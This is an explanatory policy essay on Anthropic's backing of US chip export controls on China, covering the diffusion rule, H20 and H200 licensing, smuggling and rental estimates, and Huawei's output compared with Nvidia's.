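# Anthropic's support for chip export controls and its proposals for AI rules at home

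## Chips, computing power and the two kinds of rule

Anthropic, an American AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, develops the Claude family of models. Since early 2025 it has urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips out of China, in effect asking for a legal limit on another country's computing power. For most of that time its domestic requests were much more modest, mainly that developers publish their safety procedures and test results and that the government make it easier to build data centres. Those requests grew in 2026, when it called for mandatory testing in June, slower progress in September and legal speed limits in November. In early December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held that the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers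 Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

The contrast is puzzling because a technology dangerous enough to restrict abroad would seem to need more than disclosure at home. Restrictions abroad and at home would also affect Anthropic's business differently. Anthropic buys and rents chips but does not sell them, so a ban on sales to China takes revenue from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, but not directly from Anthropic. A limit on computing power inside the United States would apply to Anthropic itself.

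The two kinds of rule also have very different political support. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren said that she wanted to rein in unlimited AI development. But she added that she had met no American, whatever their view of AI regulation, who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

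### What compute is and how to count it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Unlike ordinary processors, these chips perform huge numbers of calculations at the same time (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter. In training, the computer must also work backwards from the model's errors to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again.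 The usual estimate is therefore six FLOP per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^26 FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only that fraction counts. An Nvidia H200 chip can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. If the developer gets 40% of that peak in practice, the training run takes about 100 days on 29,000 H200s.

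Running the finished model takes less compute per token than training it, at two FLOP per parameter, but it continues for as long as people use the model. An answer of a thousand tokens from the same model takes about 10^15 FLOP. At a billion answers a day, the developer uses as much compute in a hundred days as the whole training run did. A shortage of chips therefore limits a country's ability both to train models and to run them. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds a third need for chips, the experiments through which researchers find better methods.

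With those better methods, the same number of FLOPs yields more capability over time. CNAS cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. It argues that compute remains decisive, because each advance at the frontier has continued to require far more of it.

### Why a few firms make control possible

Ideas are hard to keep in one country. Researchers talk, papers circulate, and a rival can train its own model on a better model's outputs, which is called distillation. Compute is easier to contain because, as CNAS points out, it is physical and has a narrow supply chain.

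The chip supply chain depends on just one or two firms at several points. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. To print the finest circuits, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce and comes from three companies. Building a rival to any of these firms takes many years and a lot of money, so a government that can give orders to a handful of companies can shape the world's supply of chips.

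Most of this production happens outside the United States. US law applies to it through the foreign direct product rule, which requires a US licence for goods made abroad with certain US technology, as if they were exported from the United States. The latest revision of the chip rules keeps that rule's worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

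Control over chip exports is still far from complete. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia itself had complied with the rules.

### How an export licence works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods. An exporter checks whether its product is on the list, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If that combination requires a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides with other agencies.

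The review policy that BIS attaches to a category strongly affects whether an applicant gets a license. Applicants can expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each application. Switching from one policy to the other can open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled goods.

The rule of 15 January 2026 on the H200, printed in the Federal Register (2026), made such a change. It covers chips sold in China and Macau with a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP measures a chip's speed as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away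 from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume of that product shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

BIS can issue such rules without advance notice or public comment because the 2018 act exempts it from the usual procedure. It also doesn't need a vote in Congress, which is one reason some members have proposed bills to write the limits into law.

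### The controls on China since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019. In October 2022, under President Biden, it added controls on AI chips, which cut China off from Nvidia's A100 and anything stronger. The 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower connections but almost the same processing speed. In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and based the controls on processing performance.

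Nvidia then built the H20 to fit the new limits, which measured processing speed but not memory. The H20 has about 15% of the processing speed of the H100, the company's leading chip at the time, but more memory and faster access to it. That made it weak for training but quite good for running models, where memory is often the bottleneck.

The Biden administration's last step, the diffusion rule, extended chip controls well beyond China. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025 and sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few restrictions, while countries in the lowest tier, including China, could not buy the chips. The countries in between received quotas. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* lists them in H100 equivalents: 1,700 chips for a buyer without any licence, 50,000 per country for unverified organisations,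 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington, and up to 320,000 for companies that met strict security standards. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration began to withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

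Meanwhile, policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. The administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after intense lobbying by Huang. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it then announced that it would take 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far stronger chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The January 2026 rule put this policy into effect.

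In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under Chinese import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

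By then Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, was holding back chips that Washington had approved. The US had cleared the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

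In the same story, Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, and no plans for more. That is hard to reconcile with the count of 600,000 chips, because it would mean $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Either much of that stock comes from other sales or the count is too high.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally get around these controls by renting computing power. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Firms such as Megaspeed, based in Singapore, filled data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

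The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule now requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule, which the government had stopped defending eighteen months earlier.

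Oddly, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the measure, according to the agency's press release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, took this as proof that Commerce had resisted until the White House forced it to act. This is his inference, but it fits the reports about the hurried approvals.

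The main rules in early December 2026 are these:

| Transaction | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stronger than the H200 class, to China | Licence, presumption of denial | Federal Register |
| H200 class and below, from the US to China | Licence, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions | Federal Register |
| Chips for data centres anywhere that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies | Licence, case-by-case review; commercial recommender systems exempt | Morrison Foerster |
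| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions | Bureau of Industry and Security |

### Caps and thresholds

A law can set a compute cap or a compute threshold. A cap limits how much compute a developer may use for one training run, in total or for one purpose. A threshold is an amount above which duties such as testing or publication begin, and it forbids nothing by itself. If a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 would require it to do tests and paperwork but let it train the model, while a cap of 10^26 would limit it to a third of the planned compute.

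The chip rules include both caps and thresholds. The diffusion rule's national quotas were caps, and so is the provision that limits China's purchases of a chip to half of American volume. The November rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, above which it requires a supplier to apply for a licence to rent computing power to a Chinese company. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, which could complete roughly a fortieth of a 10^26-operation training run in a hundred days.

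The effect of a compute threshold depends on the duty it triggers. Every developer can meet a duty to publish a document and carry on, but if developers need a licence and the authority always refuses it, the threshold works as a cap. California's 2025 frontier AI law mainly requires disclosure from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Some safety advocates want a US cap that would stop Anthropic and its American competitors at a fixed amount of compute, however much they disclosed.

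## The chip controls Anthropic asked for in its 2025 submissions

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic wrote to the US government twice about how many AI chips other countries should be able to buy. The first letter, dated 6 March, went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In it, Anthropic (2025) asked for tighter chip controls, government testing of AI models and a large expansion of the power supply. The second, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (RIN 0694-AJ90)* (2025), went to the Commerce Department on 29 April. It dealt only with the diffusion rule, which companies would have to obey from 15 May.

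Anthropic wrote both letters in the language of national rivalry. In March it endorsed the aim of strengthening America's "dominance and leadership", and a heading in the April letter is about securing "America's AI Dominance". Anthropic credited the first Trump administration with starting the policy and suggested fitting its proposals to the president's America First Investment Policy. Some of this was surely tact, since the administration used the same vocabulary. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the notice that scrapped the rule two weeks later, ends with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance".

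But Anthropic also made a forecast that, if right, would justify strong language. It expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, and wrote in April that the first country to build it would gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It also reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model at the time, gave better advice than earlier models on key steps towards a biological weapon. Anthropic used this result in March to argue for government testing, and in April, writing about chip exports, it concluded that the United States must keep the technology out of the wrong hands.

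### The rule that Anthropic wanted to keep

The diffusion rule was based on the idea that only large clusters of chips can train the most advanced models. According to its text on the US government's govinfo site, BIS wanted those clusters to be in countries with a low risk of misuse or of resale to forbidden buyers, known as diversion.

The 18 allies in the top tier were mostly in Western Europe and East Asia. Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were not included, although all belong to NATO. About 150 countries were in the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that this put India, Israel and Switzerland alongside Yemen. The rule kept the existing near-total ban for the bottom tier, some two dozen places including China.

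A middle-tier country could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit. BIS set most of the limits in total processing performance (TPP), the speed measure used in the export rules, added up over all the chips:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
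| Ordinary licences, if the government gave security assurances | Up to 1,580 million per country | Up to 100,000 |
| A data-centre company that BIS had validated for that country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| A validated company from a top-tier country | 7% of the company's own computing power in any one country, 25% in all of them together | No fixed number |

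US-based companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), officials would presume approval of ordinary licences until a country reached its quota and then refuse further applications. Small orders and purchases by validated companies did not count towards the quota, so a country could host more than 50,000 chips.

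BIS set the limits for nationally validated companies about a year behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to need, but it kept the national quota the same until the end of 2027. CSIS calculated that a quota of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's next chip, the B200, or 13,000 of the GB300 after that. The country's total computing power would be the same, but it would fall further behind American companies, whose purchases at home had no limit.

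The rule also required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic supported "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" in both letters, although such a control could apply to its own products. The burden would have been fairly light, because the rule exempted American and allied companies that took certain security measures, unless they were exporting to embargoed countries.

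### The H20

When Anthropic wrote to OSTP, the clearest gap in the rules was the H20, which Nvidia had built to fit the limits. Anthropic admitted that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training, but argued that it was excellent at generating text, which newer training methods depend on. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts.

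In April Anthropic cited press reports that Nvidia had shipped a million H20s to China in 2024 and that Chinese companies had since ordered 1.3 million more, for $16 billion. An H20 has 15% of an H100's speed, so the new orders alone equal about 195,000 H100s. That is nearly four times the three-year quota the diffusion rule gave India under ordinary licences. Allowing sales on that scale would have undermined a system meant to contain China, so this request was consistent with the rule's logic.

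The administration began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and Anthropic applauded the requirement in its second letter. But the control lasted only about three months, and Chinese buyers can now get the H200 under licence, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed.

### Large data centres and small orders

Under the diffusion rule, a government in the middle tier could double its country's quota by promising to protect the chips. Anthropic wanted to make such a promise mandatory for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies, its government would have to sign an agreement with Washington. The agreement would require the government to align its export controls with American ones, act against chip smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.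 In April Anthropic added that the security measures should also address Chinese customers who use the chips remotely.

Anthropic's condition would have required an agreement between governments in some cases where the rule didn't. Under the rule, a validated company in Malaysia, for example, could have built up 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 without the Malaysian government signing anything, although BIS strongly encouraged applicants to get government assurances first. If the United States had classed Malaysia as high-risk, Anthropic's condition would have made the company wait for a treaty-like deal between the two countries. Anthropic didn't name the high-risk countries or make clear whether the 50,000 chips referred to one site or to all the sites in a country.

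In the April letter, Anthropic also asked for the rule to be loosened. It suggested that middle-tier countries with good data-centre security and technology controls should be able to "move tiers" and obtain more chips through the same kind of government agreement. The rule let such countries double their quota but set out no path into the top tier. CSIS similarly recommended a "Tier 2A" with larger quotas and faster approvals, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, wanted to keep the tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better. Anthropic did not say how many extra chips a country should get, so it is hard to judge how much looser the rule would have become.

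Buyers could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic asked the government to lower that limit. It left the new figure to the End-User Review Committee, the group of agencies that also decides which foreign companies go on the US trade blacklist. Anthropic accepted that the committee would have to weigh smuggling against legitimate trade. A lower limit would have required more universities and ordinary companies to apply for licenses, giving BIS more applications to review.

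The rule's limit applied to everything a buyer received in a calendar year from all sellers combined, and the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. Sellers also had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of the April letter, understates how strict the rule was when it says that people could avoid scrutiny by making several purchases just below the limit.

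A smuggler would therefore have needed several buyers, at least on paper, but shell companies are cheap. Seventeen of them, each buying the maximum, could have collected about 29,000 H100s in a year for about $680 million. That is enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a hundred days, so the gap was real even though Anthropic's explanation of it was imprecise.

None of these changes happened, because the administration abandoned the whole rule on 13 May 2025. This left many countries with far looser controls than the limits Anthropic had criticised. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil faced no general licence requirement for any quantity of chips until BIS introduced one in November 2026. The new rule also covers remote use by Chinese companies, an issue Anthropic had raised in April 2025. It puts the duty on the companies involved and does not require a government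 agreement.

Anthropic's letters probably had little to do with that. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had briefly lost his post that month.

### Enforcement money and the deadline

Export controls depend on officials being able to find out where a chip went after it was sold. In both letters Anthropic asked for more money for BIS's enforcement and for an assessment of what the agency could already do. In April it also asked for analysts and monitoring. This was the vaguest of its requests, because it named no sum. It was also the least controversial. CSIS, which criticized the diffusion rule, also wanted BIS to put more effort into enforcement and suggested automatically tracking where chips are installed.

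Only Congress can raise the agency's budget, so neither OSTP nor the Commerce Department could have granted this request alone. When BIS scrapped the diffusion rule, it issued guidance on how companies could protect their supply chains against diversion and warned them about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips. The announcement included no new money for enforcement.

Most urgently, Anthropic's April letter asked for the diffusion rule to take effect on 15 May even if the administration meant to change it, because Chinese companies were already stockpiling chips and a pause would give smugglers more time to buy them through third countries. BIS instead promised a replacement, and the new controls came eighteen months later.

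Some contested evidence suggests that the delay mattered. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month gap in which Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, without a licence. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a sale to any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence, wherever that company is. Administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap.

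### Nvidia's reply

Anthropic's public summary mentioned smugglers who hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson responded within two days, saying that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (quoted by Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*).

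Both incidents did happen. TechSpot reports that Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people in 2023 who were moving 70 high-end display cards with 617 pounds of lobsters. The false belly held 202 Intel processors. But those processors were ordinary computer chips, and nobody trains a frontier model on 70 display cards, so neither story shows that smugglers were supplying Chinese AI developers.

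Another of Anthropic's examples is no better. In the April letter, it described how 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million reached China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That comes to about $230 per chip, around 1% of the price of an H100, so these cannot have been leading AI chips.

Anthropic was right that chips were being smuggled, but the baby bumps and lobsters were poor examples, and it had stronger evidence. Prosecutors in Singapore were pursuing a $390 million fraud case over servers that, according to Anthropic, contained Nvidia chips and were meant for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic also cited a report in The Information about several smuggling networks that regularly handled deals of more than $100 million. In the statement that Nolan quotes, Nvidia responded to the claims about baby bumps and lobsters but not to the one about the servers. By December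 2026 even Huang believed that smuggling was happening.

Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than the interest of any one company. Both companies had money at stake. Huang had warned that the diffusion rule would force Nvidia to retreat from the rest of the world as it had from China. Anthropic was competing for scarce chips, and quotas on foreign buyers would have left more for American ones. In its April letter, Anthropic complained that supply limited how much compute American developers could get.

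### Whether quotas would have driven partners away

Critics outside the industry worried more about the middle tier. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that quotas on about 150 countries would reduce demand for American chips, push those countries towards Chinese technology and enrich a few favoured cloud companies. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, objected that the rule pressured governments to choose between the United States and China. CSIS thought a slower shift more likely, with middle-tier countries building modest chips of their own and relying on freely available Chinese models.

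The prediction about demand is the weakest part of this case. Brookings treated the 25% limit as a cap on American sales to the middle tier, but it applied to where a validated data-centre company installed the chips it owned. Such a company could meet the limit fairly easily, since more than three quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in top-tier countries, according to CSIS. As long as Nvidia could sell every chip it made, a chip that Malaysia could not buy would have gone to another buyer. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, could not have filled the gap quickly. CSIS put its output at 1.8 million weaker chips by the end of 2025, most of which China would need itself.

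The risk of resentment is harder to dismiss. Malaysia had about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for 3,500 by 2027. CSIS expected it to suffer most, so its government had perhaps the best reason to feel aggrieved. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to lease 628 megawatts there, which was the kind of business that worried Washington.

Anthropic's answer to such countries was that better security would get them more chips. But it also praised the foreign quotas for ensuring that companies built AI infrastructure "in America and by American firms", because it feared that data centres would otherwise move abroad as solar panel and battery production had. This argument made the offer less convincing, since a partner country that fixed its smuggling problem could still do nothing about an American wish to keep data centres at home.

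When BIS scrapped the rule, it cited the critics' objection that downgrading dozens of countries to second-tier status would have harmed relations with them. CSIS had thought Trump was more likely to keep the rule and expand it. Companies never had to comply, so nobody can say whether partners would have turned away.

In November 2026, BIS singled out five countries for licences. CSIS had expected the diffusion rule to hurt four of them: Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion, as Anthropic had, and this time it set no national quotas. American companies can still build large data centres in the five countries under the exemption that Morrison Foerster describe, while local companies have to get a licence from Washington first.

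## How chip controls are meant to keep China behind, and whether they do

Anthropic's case for chip controls rests on five claims. Controls leave China with fewer AI chips, so Chinese companies do smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Their models are therefore weaker, the American lead grows, and an authoritarian state has less power than it otherwise would. Each claim depends on the one before it, so an error in any of them would undermine the policy.

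In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Many people concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the release made the controls more important. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which presents two scenarios for the year 2028, extends his argument and adds figures.

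### Why cheaper training makes chips worth more

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers put more compute into training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. If someone finds a training method that is twice as efficient, the model that solves 40% costs only $5 million. Because a smarter model is worth so much, companies spend the saving, and usually more, on training a better one.

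Having more chips remains an advantage when methods improve. In Amodei's example, a company with ten times the computing power of a rival using the same methods is 20 points ahead before they adopt a new method and still 20 points ahead afterward. He wrote that DeepSeek's innovations were real, but that American developers would soon use them too, on far more chips.

Amodei also thought DeepSeek's innovations were less surprising than they looked. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at about $6 million. Amodei compared this with the few tens of millions of dollars Anthropic had spent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than the billions mentioned in press reports. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold every year. DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so its much lower cost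 roughly fit that trend.

DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei thought the big American developers had only two or three times as many, so DeepSeek was not short of chips by the standards of the time. He expected the controls to matter later, because building AI smarter than almost all humans, which he thought would probably happen in 2026 or 2027, would take millions of chips.

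Efficiency gains do weaken the controls in one way, by lowering the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, though they leave China's relative disadvantage unchanged. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $6 million in two years. If some level of skill is enough to break into power grids, chip controls can delay a country from reaching it but can't prevent it permanently. Amodei hoped that AI systems would help build better AI systems, so that the leader could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

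### The chips China makes

In the 2028 paper, Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by McGuire, a former State Department official who supports the controls. He took the speed of each chip from the two companies' published plans and multiplied it by an assumed number of chips. Anthropic used his high case, which is less favourable to its argument than his middle case. The high case assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. The middle case assumes half as many, which puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

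Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, reached a similar result by estimating how much memory Huawei could get for its chips. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, while Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, that figure could stay around 1% until 2028.

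Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That is an American advantage of about seven to one. Comparing only Huawei with Nvidia gives twenty-five to one, but this leaves out the AI chips made by Google and Amazon and the many American chips that Chinese companies use.

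Critics expect the controls to shrink the advantage in the long run by pushing China to build its own industry. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity was also leading Chinese engineers to develop software that used computing power more efficiently. Some evidence on chips supports the critics. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese products have started to compete seriously with Nvidia's for running models, though not for training them. The consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory only one generation behind the leaders.

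The American ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while the ban on selling advanced chipmaking machines limits what Huawei can offer them. So far the second effect looks larger. Epoch estimates that Huawei nearly doubled its output between 2025 and 2026. But its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and is slower than Huawei's own previous chip, the 910C. Many of the 910Cs contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of these processors in 2023 and 2024, so Huawei's best product depended partly on a breach of the controls. Epoch also rates Chinese memory lower than Futurum does, placing it two generations behind.

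Allowing more sales might not slow Huawei down. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, argues that American chips would add to China's total supply and probably do little to hold back its own production. This is convincing for the next few years, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and will sell every one it makes. The critics' case is stronger over a decade, because Chinese engineers who get used to writing software for Huawei's chips will need Nvidia less, even if the controls end. The Asia Society points to another long-term cost, lost sales for American makers of chipmaking equipment.

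Beijing also limits China's supply of chips. When it rejected Nvidia's weaker H20 in 2025, McGuire thought it was almost certainly bargaining for something better. The United States then approved the H200, and Beijing kept most of those out as well. The Institute for Progress (2026) had estimated that the H200 rule could let in up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. By Epoch's higher estimate of Huawei's output, a million H200s would only about double the supply. On either estimate, a large part of China's shortage in 2026 resulted from Beijing's own choice rather than from American controls.

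### The chips China smuggles and rents

Amodei responded to worries about smuggling by arguing that it could never be large enough to undermine the controls. He wrote in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's computing power. To reach this figure, Epoch counted chips missing from legal supply chains, using indictments and press investigations, and separately estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the size of their deals. The reported cases of missing chips come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Its middle assumption is that only a quarter is detected, and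 uncertainty about this share is the main reason its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The biggest smuggling case is the one Anthropic cites in the 2028 paper. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to Epoch, that figure is what Supermicro sold to a front company, and the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China, although prosecutors believe most of the servers went there. The servers work out at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, all the smuggling in Epoch's middle estimate would be worth about $12 billion. Smugglers apparently moved more than Amodei had thought they could easily hide, but they did not move millions of chips, and they took two years and some of them got caught.

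Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Nvidia long dismissed reports of chip smuggling. When the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that dealers had sold $1 billion of its restricted chips in China, Nvidia replied that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Huang first acknowledged the smuggling in his Senate testimony, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His acknowledgment settles whether smuggling happens, but estimates of its scale still depend on assumptions like Epoch's.

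Rented chips may matter more than smuggled ones. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips that could not legally have been shipped to them in China. Renting chips this way was generally legal until November 2026. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that big American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and don't publish the share rented to Chinese customers. If that share were just 5%, it would come to 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's middle estimate of the number smuggled.

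### From fewer chips to weaker models

Chinese companies train their models with less computing power than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot, each took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its rougher estimates for two American models from 2025 are much higher, at 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI.

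Export controls are one explanation for the difference, and a shortage of money is another. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by the Institute for Progress, blamed "bans on shipments of advanced chips" and said money had never been a problem. But Chan, a China specialist who testified to a House committee in April 2026, named access to both capital and compute as constraints. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch.

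Grey-market prices are better evidence of the controls' effect than either side's statements. One dealer in Epoch's records bought about $50 million of chips and sold them for $103 million. Chinese companies would not pay double if they could get enough chips legally, so the controls must have made chips scarcer, at least for those buyers.

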